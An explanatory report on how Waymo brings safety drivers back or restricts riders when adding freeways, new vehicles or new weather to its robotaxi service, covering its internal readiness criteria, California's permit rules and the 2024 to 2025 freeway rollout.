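# Returning to supervised operation when driverless operators add freeways, new vehicles or new weather

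## Supervised, employee-only and driverless operation

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, is the largest operator of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, in the United States. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and its taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When Waymo adds something new, such as freeways, snow or another model of car, it often puts a trained driver back behind the wheel for a time or lets only its own staff ride. Distinguishing these precautions requires a few terms.

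Engineers and regulators call the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task an automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo calls its own system the Waymo Driver, a name that never refers to a person. In supervised operation, a trained employee called an autonomous specialist sits in the driver's seat while the system drives and can take over from it. Journalists often call this employee a "safety driver" or "safety operator", and Waymo's California filings use "drivered" for a car with such a person in it. In driverless operation, which Waymo also calls rider-only, no human in the car is able or expected to take over.

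The word "autonomous" can describe driving with or without a specialist in the car, and Waymo adds "fully" when it means without one. On 8 July 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it had begun driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 "autonomously with a specialist present". The same post said that it would soon drive "fully autonomously", with no specialist, in four more cities. Waymo (2022) had used "fully autonomous" in the same sense when it prepared to take the specialists out of its cars in San Francisco.

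A driving system can be installed on different base cars, or vehicle platforms. Waymo's fifth-generation system drives the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* announced the sixth generation's debut on the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr that Waymo used to call the Zeekr RT. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported the van's full release in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The IONIQ 5 also uses the sixth-generation system.

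Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A month earlier, its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. California's published figures show a total of 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Across all its cities, Waymo reported more than 4 million miles a week in June. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur about four times a week, which is one reason to look for faults before a new kind of driving reaches the whole fleet.

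### From manual driving to open service

Waymo brings a new city into service in a fairly regular order, starting with people driving the cars by hand. When the company arrived in Minneapolis, its spokesperson Chris Bonelli said in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025) that drivers would map the streets and collect data about local roads before the system drove. At this stage, the human driver is responsible for preventing crashes, as in any other car, and the people at risk are the driver and others on the street.

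In the next stage, the system drives while a specialist watches. Waymo says that on its testing trips, specialists give engineers feedback on the drive and flag local oddities, while the engineers run the same system through a virtual replica of the place. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the system alerts the specialist when it meets conditions outside its operating limits, and the specialist may take over then or at any other time. Waymo adds that specialists are more likely to take over when traffic is unusual. Both the system and the specialist can therefore prevent a crash, and the specialist shares the risk of one with other road users and any passengers.

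A safety driver's chance of preventing a crash depends on their attention, which varies from person to person and hour to hour. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) describes two failures from that year. In March, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian with a safety driver aboard. In June, a Waymo minivan crashed after its driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the system, which by Coren's account had been driving properly.

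Before the specialist leaves the car, the company formally decides that the system may operate there without unreasonable risk, a step called a readiness determination. Driverless trips then begin, usually with employees as the only passengers. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* describes the first such passenger in San Francisco in 2022, an engineer on the way to coffee and work. Waymo had a similar plan when it obtained California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that employees would ride first and that the state required at least $5 million in insurance, continuous monitoring of the cars' status and a two-way link to passengers.

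Once nobody sits at the wheel, only the driving system can prevent a crash in the moment. When something goes wrong, it must also try to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, a safe state that usually means a stop out of traffic. Waymo designs its cars to reach one in supervised operation as well, and California's definition covers a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The stop is therefore a backup to the specialist in a supervised car, but a driverless car has no specialist. A stop that ends in a live lane can itself be dangerous.

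Selected members of the public ride next. Waymo has called them Trusted Testers, and more recently it has drawn them from a list of people who express interest in its app. Waymo began this stage in three cities in September, about two months after announcing employee-only trips there (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Open service follows, when anyone can download the app and hail a car. Both steps add riders, and therefore miles driven, without giving anyone new control over the driving.

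Waymo completed the later stages of this sequence in Dallas in well under a year. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced in November 2025 that driverless driving would start there within weeks, before any public rides. The first people from the interest list rode in February 2026, and Waymo opened the service to everyone on 4 August. By then, Waymo wrote, it had carried nearly 150,000 riders from the list, so the stage limited to "selected" riders can be far larger than a small trial.

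### What an employee in the back seat can do

An employee riding as a passenger cannot take over the driving. Under Waymo's safety plan for California, riders have a "Pull over" button, on the car's screen and in the app, and a button to call the company's support staff. When a rider presses "Pull over", the system looks for a suitable place and stops the car there. Riders may not touch the steering wheel or other controls. Employees have the same buttons as other riders, and neither works as an emergency brake.

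The employee-only stage limits who is exposed inside the car. Employees know more than customers about the risks, and 9to5Google reported that the riders in Waymo's early passenger tests in San Francisco were employees who had volunteered. People outside the car have not volunteered, and they encounter the same vehicle whether or not its passenger works for Waymo. They benefit only indirectly, because limiting who can ride means fewer trips, so a fault has fewer chances to hurt someone before the company finds it.

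Employees can probably also take complaints straight to the engineers, and they may be blunter than someone getting a free ride, but this is an inference about how people behave at work. When Waymo introduced the Ojai, after months of driverless trips for employees, it mentioned feedback only as a reason for offering free rides to selected members of the public.

Whether a car has a safety operator and who may ride in it are separate choices, and Waymo has combined them in several ways. Tech Brew (2021) reported that in August 2021 selected San Francisco residents could ride free with a safety operator on board "for now", so members of the public rode there under supervision before employees rode without it. For Downtown Phoenix in 2022, Waymo planned to start with employees as passengers and specialists behind the wheel. Readers therefore cannot tell from an announcement that "only employees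 are riding" whether anyone can intervene. Below, "employee-only riding" always means driverless trips.

### What staff outside the car can do

Driverless cars are still supported by remote assistance staff, some of them thousands of miles away. They answer the system's questions or suggest a path, for instance around an obstruction, but do not drive the car continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's staff respond to requests from the system, which may reject their advice, and do not continuously monitor any car. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

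Remote help is a poor substitute for a specialist in the car when a crash is seconds away. The median one-way connection delay is short, at about 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad, but a person still has to look at the scene and reply. Waymo describes the help as arriving "in a matter of seconds", and at 65 miles an hour a car covers about 95 feet in one second. Faster connections would not solve a second problem, which is that remote help normally begins with a request from the car. Software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may never send a request, even when a specialist looking through the windscreen could see the cones.

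Waymo allows one narrow form of remote movement, in which its US-based event response staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles an hour to get it out of a travel lane. The company told Senator Edward Markey that this had never happened outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

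Remote advice can also make matters worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The system is free to reject bad advice, but this incident shows that it does not always do so. A single incident does not show how often this happens. The frequency of assistance is even harder to judge because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned declined to disclose it.

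### Most of the fleet stays driverless

A company that returns to supervised operation seldom puts a driver back in every car. It approves its system for particular roads, speeds, places, times and weather (together, its operational design domain), and on particular vehicles, so it can add a specialist to supervise one new element and leave the rest unchanged. In July 2026, Waymo had specialists in its IONIQ 5s while its Jaguars continued to carry the public without them.

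In mid-November 2026, Waymo's cars could carry passengers across San Francisco with no one at the wheel, but they needed a specialist in the front seat to drive themselves on US 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, after cars entered lanes closed for construction. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, but its spokesperson said in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that freeway testing continued with specialists at the wheel. Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* reported that rides on city streets also continued.

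The freeway case is literally a return, because the public had already been riding on those roads without a specialist. More often, Waymo puts the specialist in a car or on a road that it has not yet opened to driverless trips. The company is then returning to supervised operation, but no service already approved to run without a specialist is doing so. Sometimes Waymo leaves the driver's seat empty and restricts who can ride. When it opened Dallas to everyone in August 2026, it was already running driverless tests at the terminals of Love Field airport, where the public could not yet ride, and it planned to do the same on the city's freeways. Waymo called those freeway tests "the final step before offering these routes to public riders".

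In its California filing, Waymo also reserves the right to restrict operations at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather, for some or all of its cars. A street may therefore have no robotaxis on a bad night only because Waymo has told the fleet to avoid it, with no specialist involved.

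## Which changes need a new safety decision

Before Waymo adds a new kind of road, vehicle or weather to its driverless service, its managers must decide that the system is ready, and in California state officials often have to approve the change too. Waymo has published the criteria its managers use, and California has published a list of the changes that need approval. Neither automatically requires a specialist to return to the driver's seat for any particular change. California requires a human driver when a company starts testing and can order one back if something goes wrong, but otherwise Waymo largely decides whether to use one.

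### What the operational design domain covers

SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD). It is the operating conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function", as quoted in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). These can include the weather, the area, the time of day and the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. Waymo's system is at Level 4 on SAE's scale of automation, which means it needs no human driver as long as it stays inside its ODD. A Level 5 system could operate everywhere, according to the international standard *Road Vehicles*.

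California rewrote its definition in April 2026. The earlier version, in the *California Code of Regulations*, included the geographic area, the type of road, the speed range and conditions such as weather and daylight. The new version, in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, omits area and speed. A company that carries the public still needs approval to enter a new area or to raise its top speed substantially, which limits the effect of the change.

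The ODD that California has approved for Waymo is very broad. Waymo's January 2026 filing lists every type of road a taxi can use, from freeways to driveways, at all speed limits, at all hours and in all rain and fog. The two main limits are that the cars must stay within mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, and that they may not drive without a specialist when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Apart from the map, the description had not changed since March 2025. Until the state restricted freeway driving in November 2026, Waymo therefore had permission to decide when to start driving without a specialist on any freeway on the map.

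The ODD does not include the car itself, so Waymo's description applies equally to the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, but a safety result from one may not hold for the other. For example, Waymo uses simulation to predict whether its system would avoid a crash by braking hard. The simulation is useful only if the simulated car brakes like the real one, which Waymo checks on closed courses, as Webb and colleagues explain. A van with a different weight or sensor placement could perform differently on the same street in the same weather. Waymo would have to measure the difference before relying on old results.

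*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that define the context of a safety decision: the ODD, the vehicle, how the company operates it and the planned scale of the service.

Two cities can also pose different risks within the same ODD. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rain. A system may be approved for downpours up to a certain strength, but one city may get much more rain than another. Waymo can respond by allowing fewer miles in the city where it is less certain of the conditions.

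### Waymo's readiness determination

Webb and colleagues name four changes that require a readiness determination: a software upgrade, a major hardware change, a significant expansion of the ODD, and a move to a new operating mode, such as taking the specialist out of the car. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo promises the same analysis for "safety-relevant" software updates, brand-new areas and new vehicle platforms. Words such as "significant" and "safety-relevant" leave Waymo to judge whether a change is large enough to require a new determination.

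Each determination covers one combination of ODD, vehicle and use. A car approved for residential streets with a 25 mph limit, for instance, may need a new determination before it drives on roads with a mix of speeds. Waymo sets performance targets before the review and delays the change if the system misses them, while engineers work on the problem.

Much of the evidence comes from what Waymo calls simulated deployments, which estimate how a new software version would perform with nobody at the wheel. Engineers can replay recordings of past drives with the new software in control. They can also test it on public roads with a specialist on board, then simulate what would have happened if the specialist had not taken over. Replay covers far more driving, but road tests are more credible because the new software actually drove nearly all the way. Webb and colleagues considered neither method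 sufficient alone. A specialist in a test car therefore helps provide evidence as well as acting as a safeguard.

Favarò and colleagues set out the twelve criteria that Waymo applied in 2025. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), the journal version published in January 2026, lists the same twelve.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
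| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids crashes that other road users set in motion, compared with a reference driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
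| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must retrieve |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and in traffic |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Situations with a high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
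| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and progress in closing them |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring of cars in use, with the option of suspending service |

The reference driver in the fourth criterion can be a model of an unimpaired person who is already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

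Waymo uses all twelve criteria for every candidate release. The guidelines do not specify which criteria need new evidence after a particular kind of change, but what each one measures is a fairly good guide.

A new type of road mostly affects the criteria about driving behaviour. For a freeway, Waymo needs predicted collision rates at freeway speeds and a benchmark from human drivers in similar conditions. It also has to reassess stops, which are more dangerous in a fast lane than on a side street. Favarò and colleagues include improper stops near high-speed routes under the sixth criterion. The eighth criterion probably needs new work too, because freeways have few pedestrians but regularly have road workers and stranded motorists. Waymo also reviews whether its support staff are ready for the change and for incidents that may follow. Favarò and colleagues give adding freeways to surface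 streets as an example of such a change.

For a new vehicle, the review should start with system safety, cybersecurity and the written requirements, which all depend on the base car, its sensors and its computers. Collision avoidance tests may also need repeating, for the reasons given above about braking and sensor positions. Evidence about traffic law should carry over more easily, since a van and an SUV must obey the same stop signs. Waymo may add special reviews for a new base vehicle or a new set of sensors, which suggests it does not consider the twelve criteria enough for such a large change.

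A new climate affects both the hardware and the driving. Snow can cover sensors and lane markings, and ice lengthens stopping distances, so earlier results for hazards and collision avoidance may no longer apply. The system must also recognise when conditions are too bad and stop somewhere safe, which makes the sixth criterion important again. A fair human benchmark is also harder to find. Webb and colleagues note that data on human crashes are plentiful, but the part that matches a particular ODD is difficult to isolate.

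For each change, Waymo combines tests of the new configuration with data from earlier releases that are still relevant to how the car behaves. Outsiders cannot check how well it does this because the published guidelines leave out the targets. The guidelines describe comparing predicted collisions with a human benchmark, but not how much better than the benchmark a system must be before it can drive in fog.

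### Who decides, and when a specialist returns

Waymo makes the decision internally in three tiers. First, an expert "owner" of each evaluation method reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders then weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which also approves the targets in advance, makes the final decision. The board includes executives from safety, engineering and product teams, so its members include people responsible for launching the service as well as for its safety. Separate staff check the reasoning behind the process, but they also work for Waymo.

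Favarò and colleagues write that the board decides how to introduce a release as well as whether to approve it. The board can leave difficult conditions, such as denser fog, out of the approved ODD. It can also introduce the software to the fleet in stages, limit the total miles or allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. Their list of options does not include putting a specialist in the driver's seat, though they do not present it as complete. The options they name all reduce how often a driverless car encounters a risk, whereas a specialist may be able to prevent a crash once the car has encountered one.

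None of Waymo's three safety papers gives a rule for when a specialist must return. The 2020 paper comes closest. In it, Webb and colleagues apply the sequence from manual to supervised to driverless operation to new places and conditions, but they do not say how new a place or condition must be to restart the sequence. At the time, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles with its system, only 74,000 of them driverless, so the question of bringing specialists back had hardly come up.

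The later papers concentrate on driverless service. Favarò and colleagues exclude testing with specialists from their 2023 paper and refer readers to a separate publication on it. The 2025 guidelines explain how Waymo approves a release, but not how it chooses beforehand between a supervised test and a driverless one.

Waymo seems to treat supervision as the default for anything that has not yet passed a review. Webb and colleagues call the specialist a "risk mitigation" and say that Waymo's scrutiny is most detailed when it removes one. On this reading, Waymo can put specialists in its first cars on a new kind of road without a special decision, but it needs one to take them out. This interpretation fits most of what the company does, but it leaves open which changes are small enough to go straight to driverless cars.

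Waymo has a different process for problems in service it has already approved. Engineers are on call day and night and can restrict all or part of the fleet. A committee may also limit operations after learning of a problem from outside Waymo, such as a safety recall by the maker of a base car. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that single events have blocked entire deployments and led to restrictions on active ones. After such a restriction, specialists might keep testing while the public service stops, but according to the papers, that choice is also up to Waymo's managers.

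### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits that lead to public service. A drivered testing permit requires a test driver at the wheel, and a driverless testing permit removes that requirement. A deployment permit allows the company to offer commercial rides to the public. During testing, members of the public may ride only if the company receives no payment for the ride.

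Under the April 2026 rules, a new company must begin with a safety driver, move on to driverless testing and only then apply for deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles at each phase. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

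The safety case must cover more when the driver leaves. California DMV requires sections on the ODD and on remote assistance only for driverless testing and deployment, presumably because a test driver can take over. Before deploying driverless cars, a company must also show how it will replace some of what a driver does. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a backup communications network for monitoring the cars and an explanation of what happens if the connection fails. Since July 2026, the company has also had to certify that emergency officials can reach informed staff by telephone within 30 seconds.

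Waymo has held a deployment permit since September 2021, so it applies for amendments instead of starting again. The rules require an amendment for seven kinds of change:

- a different SAE level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 mph in maximum speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as snow or fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
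- different days or hours of operation

Waymo's approved ODD already includes every relevant type of road, every speed limit and every hour, so the changes most likely to need an amendment are a new area, driverless operation on widespread snow or ice, and a new vehicle. Its January filing listed only the I-PACE and the Ojai as deployment vehicles, so Waymo would need to amend the permit before adding the Hyundai IONIQ 5 to its commercial service.

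To get an amendment, a company must update its safety case and complete at least 25,000 test miles across the intended ODD. California DMV accepts miles from either testing permit, with or without a driver, so a company with the right permits could do all of this testing without a driver. However, some changes also require an application under the driverless testing permit, which may make supervised testing the quicker way to begin.

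The 25,000-mile minimum is also small compared with what Waymo drives. At the volume it reported in June 2026, its fleet covered that distance in about an hour. The requirement ensures some driving in the new conditions, but 25,000 miles is far too few to measure the rate of rare crashes. The decision must therefore depend mostly on the safety case and the DMV's judgement of it.

The DMV has broad discretion in that judgement. It approves a deployment if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, and it may consult outside experts. The rules do not define unreasonable risk, according to a legal analysis on Inside Global Tech. Waymo uses the same phrase for its internal standard. The company and the state can therefore agree that a car must be free of unreasonable risk without publishing a number that would settle whether a particular car meets that standard.

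The rules on bringing back a driver are clearest when something has gone wrong. The DMV can then require a test driver or support staff in the car, but it can also choose other restrictions, such as reducing the fleet, the hours or the ODD. The November 2026 bar on driverless freeway driving, for example, limited Waymo by road type. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", meaning severe injury is substantially likely before it can finish investigating, it can impose restrictions immediately. To have them lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

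These permits do not apply in Arizona or Texas. After California barred freeway rides, Waymo stopped them in every market, including Phoenix and the Texas cities, where it chose to do so. Its internal review covers all those cities, which is another reason the company's judgement matters more than California's list.

### One approval for a larger area and a new van

In California, Waymo also needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides. The DMV decides whether the cars can safely use the roads, while the Commission reviews passenger safety. Waymo must give the Commission a plan that explains, among other things, how riders find the right car and contact support, and what staff do if someone outside the car threatens a rider. Waymo must submit a new filing if a change materially affects the plan.

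Waymo's most recent expansion went through both agencies. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved driverless deployment in more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and approved the Ojai for both the old and new areas. The 25,000-mile minimum for amendments was not yet in force, because the state adopted the new rules five months later. Waymo sent its updated passenger plan to the Commission on 28 January 2026.

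The California Public Utilities Commission's staff took six and a half months to approve Waymo's advice letter. In May they asked Waymo for more information on how it stops children from riding alone and how it protects riders during major disruptions to the service. Neither question was about whether the Ojai drives as well as the Jaguar. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the approval on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's. In 2024, staff had approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles six weeks after it filed the plan.

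Two protests show how the Commission and the DMV divide the work. San Diego's transit agency worried that stopped Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The agency and its taxicab committee also objected to the effect on taxi drivers and the lack of local control. The Commission's staff rejected the protests because they raised matters outside the review. The staff wrote that questions about safe operation on the road belonged to the DMV, which had approved the expansion about three months before the protests were due.

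The two approvals allowed Waymo to run a paid service in a new area with a new van, but did not settle when its specialists should leave the vehicles. They covered the whole area on the same day, but did not require Waymo to treat every place in it the same way. In its filing, Waymo said that it completes "a thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area. It did not say how many supervised miles this involves or whether the Ojai would need more than the Jaguar. It also described its technology as "highly transferable" to new places, which could be a reason to do less supervised testing in each one.

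### Changes that usually bring no driver back

Routine software releases are probably the most frequent changes. Waymo can make them without returning specialists to the cars that carry passengers, but each release still needs an internal determination. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo introduces a release in stages and monitors it more closely at first to see whether the cars perform as predicted. It also compares each version with the last on a range of measures that it can check often, to help judge whether performance has improved.

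Waymo combines simulation with road tests, so specialists may still supervise new software in test cars before its release, while the public rides without them on the old version. Passengers would not see this return to supervised operation.

California's list of changes that require a permit amendment does not mention software. The DMV can suspend a permit if a company deploys driving functions that it never disclosed, so a company cannot treat a major new ability as a routine update. But a software release that makes the company's cars change lanes differently could affect every trip they make in the state without requiring an amendment.

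The state requires an amendment for longer hours, with the same 25,000-mile minimum as for a new type of road, although a later closing time on familiar streets seems a much smaller step than a first freeway. Night driving, however, could be a serious change for a system that has only worked in daylight. Waymo's California permit already covers all hours, so Waymo can close part of the service at night and reopen it later without asking the DMV. Neither its safety papers nor its January filing describes specialists returning for such a change.

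Waymo can add a few streets next to its existing service without another amendment if they lie within the map that the DMV has approved. It needs an amendment to add streets outside that map, even if they look exactly like the streets inside it.

Waymo promises to validate "any new geographical area" without specifying whether a few more blocks count as one. If the new blocks have the same kinds of junctions, speeds and weather as their neighbours, much of the existing evidence should still apply, so there is less reason to repeat a long period of supervision. A short extension that adds a railway crossing or a steep hill could be harder than a much larger one that adds only more of the same kinds of streets. The documents leave Waymo to compare the new streets with the existing ones, and give no minimum number of supervised miles for either kind of extension.

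## Freeways: from specialists to public rides, 2024 to 2025

Waymo's driverless cars carried passengers around Phoenix for years, and later around San Francisco and Los Angeles, without using the freeways that cross those cities. Waymo estimated that a trip from Phoenix's main airport to northern Scottsdale could be 50% faster by freeway. It still drove on freeways with specialists for years, then carried only employees and guests on driverless freeway trips for another 22 months, before opening those trips to the public.

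Waymo uses the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). But it had to show that the system could see, brake and merge at much higher speeds, and that a car with a fault could get out of fast traffic on its own.

### Driving at 65 mph

The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is

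distance = v²/2a

where v is the car's speed and a is the rate at which it slows down. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²). At that rate, a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 35 mph and about 60 metres from 65 mph. The speed is less than twice as high, but the distance is about 3.5 times as long because it depends on the square of the speed. Crash energy rises by the same factor.

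These distances don't include how far the car travels before the brakes act. If the system takes half a second to recognise a hazard and start braking, that adds 8 metres at 35 mph or 15 metres at 65 mph. On a wet road that halved the braking force, the car would need about 120 metres to stop from 65 mph, plus the 15 metres travelled before braking.

The sensors therefore have to pick out hazards much farther away. An object 60 metres ahead covers only about a twelfth of the area in a camera's image that it would at 17 metres. This is a particular problem with debris, because a strip of truck tyre and a dark plastic bag can look much the same from a distance. On a city street, the car can slow down for a better look with little risk, but on a freeway, braking hard for a bag could cause a rear-end crash, while hitting the tyre could damage the car or throw it off course.

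Merging adds a time limit. A car at a stop sign can wait until the road is clear, but a car on an on-ramp has to match the speed of the traffic, find a gap and enter it before the lane ends. It also has to see a long way behind. If it is doing 45 mph and another car is approaching at 65 mph in the lane it is entering, the distance between them shrinks by about 9 metres every second, or 45 metres in five seconds.

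### Getting out of traffic after a fault

A robotaxi that stops in its lane is usually a nuisance on a quiet street, but on a freeway other drivers may be approaching it at 65 mph. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 44 metres before braking and needs more than 100 metres in total to stop. If a truck ahead has been blocking the view, the driver may have much less. A stop in a freeway lane is therefore a poor minimal risk condition.

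Waymo's cars try to exit the freeway and find a safe place to stop on a nearby road, Insurance Journal reported. This avoids a stop in fast traffic, but a car that may already have a fault has to keep driving. If the next exit is a mile away, that takes about 55 seconds at 65 mph. The sensors, computers and brakes that still work must be good enough to follow the lane, change lanes and take the ramp. A shoulder may be closer, but stopping there leaves the car and its passengers beside fast traffic.

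If the system needs to stop on a freeway, a specialist in the car can usually drive to the exit by hand. Removing the specialist is therefore a bigger step on a freeway than on a street where the car can pull over. Supervised driving can show how often the system would have needed to stop, but if the specialist takes over each time, it provides little evidence of whether the system could have reached the exit alone. Waymo has to test that separately, for example by creating faults on a closed course.

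### The argument that freeways are easier

Driverless cars arguably should have started on freeways. Traffic on each carriageway moves in one direction, with no traffic lights or cars turning across its path. Pedestrians and cyclists are normally absent, lanes are wide and bends are gentle. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets. For years, carmakers have also sold systems that steer and control speed on highways.

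Those systems, however, depend on a driver who can take over. When Waymo opened freeways to the public, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" at scale with no human driver as a backup (Axios, *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*). An ordinary freeway mile is probably easier than an ordinary mile in central San Francisco. But a driverless car also has to handle the rare mile with a mattress in the road or a car spinning ahead, and a mistake at freeway speed does more harm.

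Waymo compares its predicted collisions with those of human drivers, so the low rate of human crashes on freeways makes the benchmark stricter. The company also needs more miles to show that its system meets that benchmark, because there are fewer crashes to count. A small test fleet could drive for months without coming across an overturned car.

Lane closures for road work also make freeways more complex, and they led Waymo to pause its freeway service in 2026. The absence of pedestrians and cross traffic is a good reason to expect fast early progress with a specialist on board, but a much weaker reason to remove the specialist early.

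Tesla also supervised highway trips more closely. When it began offering rides in Austin in 2025, it put its safety monitor in the driver's seat for highway trips and in the passenger seat for others, according to Insurance Journal.

### What Waymo tested

By January 2024, Waymo had driven "millions of miles" on freeways with specialists, in both cars and class 8 trucks, the heaviest class of truck on American roads. Waymo reported this in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) and said it had gradually increased freeway testing with passenger cars over the previous year.

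The trucks gave Waymo experience with merging traffic, debris and breakdowns that its street taxis could not. They were less useful for judging how the Jaguar would perform, because a loaded truck takes longer to stop, changes lanes more slowly and carries its sensors at a different height. Waymo gave a combined figure for trucks and cars, which does not show how much of the experience came from the vehicle it was about to run without a driver.

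Waymo combined public driving with closed-course tests and simulation. On a closed course, engineers can stage a hazard for a real car. In simulation, they can repeat it with small changes, such as less warning or a car in the next lane that blocks the escape route. Driving on public roads exposes the cars to ordinary traffic and sometimes to situations that engineers had not thought to test.

Axios reported that the company showed journalists videos of freeway tests involving hydroplaning vehicles, flooding and animals running across the road. *Waymo Launches Freeway Service In Bay Area and LA For Select Users*, which relays reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*, mentions simulations of an overturned car and of a motorcyclist riding between lanes. The tests also covered system failures, crashes and transitions between freeways and surface streets, according to *Self-Driving Cars on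 U.S. Freeways*. The tests of system failures are the most relevant to the problem of reaching an exit without a specialist.

Pierre Kreitmann, a principal software engineer at Waymo, told reporters that the company had studied these cases and made sure the system "can handle them all". That assurance covers only the hazards on Waymo's list. Videos of successful tests do not show how often the system failed before it succeeded, or how close it came to a crash. They are evidence that Waymo took rare events seriously, but outsiders cannot estimate the risk from them.

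Waymo's mileage figures are similarly hard to use. *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "millions of miles logged on freeways" and mentions the company's trips with employees and guests in three cities. It does not separate miles with a specialist from miles without one, or give a figure for each city. The total could be all driverless miles or include miles in which specialists sometimes took over, which would be very different evidence.

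The company also worked with police and other safety officials before it offered freeway rides to the public. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes protocols the company developed with highway patrols. Officers who find a driverless car stopped on a freeway need to know how to reach the company, whether the car might move, and how to get it and its passengers away from traffic. They need to know this beforehand because they would otherwise have to work it out next to moving cars, rather than at the kerb as they often could on a city street.

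### Employees first, then the public

Waymo announced on 8 January 2024 that employees would begin taking driverless freeway trips in Phoenix. It had offered a driverless service on the city's streets for more than three years, but did not consider that record enough to open freeway trips to the public. Employees were to give feedback on the service and the ride before other passengers joined. Because no specialist was in the car, these trips also showed whether the system could manage the whole freeway drive by itself.

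Seven months later, on 12 August 2024, Waymo opened driverless freeway rides in San Francisco to employees, citing "successful testing" on Phoenix freeways in a post quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International (2024). So the company used results from one city to support the next, but it still began with employees rather than the public.

Waymo reached the same stage in Los Angeles on 28 January 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo's autonomous robotaxis are starting to merge onto LA freeways* (2025). KTLA's *Driverless vehicles coming to Los Angeles freeways* reported that employees could at first ride on the 10, 110, 405 and 90 freeways. Waymo had begun serving the public on the city's streets only the previous November, and it did not say when paying passengers could use the freeways (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

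Guests and journalists later joined the employees on some of these trips. This meant more people could report problems, and it gave outsiders a first look at the service.

On 12 November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to some members of the public in all three areas at once. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, California had given its approval in March 2024, about 20 months earlier. This gap supports the view that the timing depended more on Waymo's own judgement than on the state's permit.

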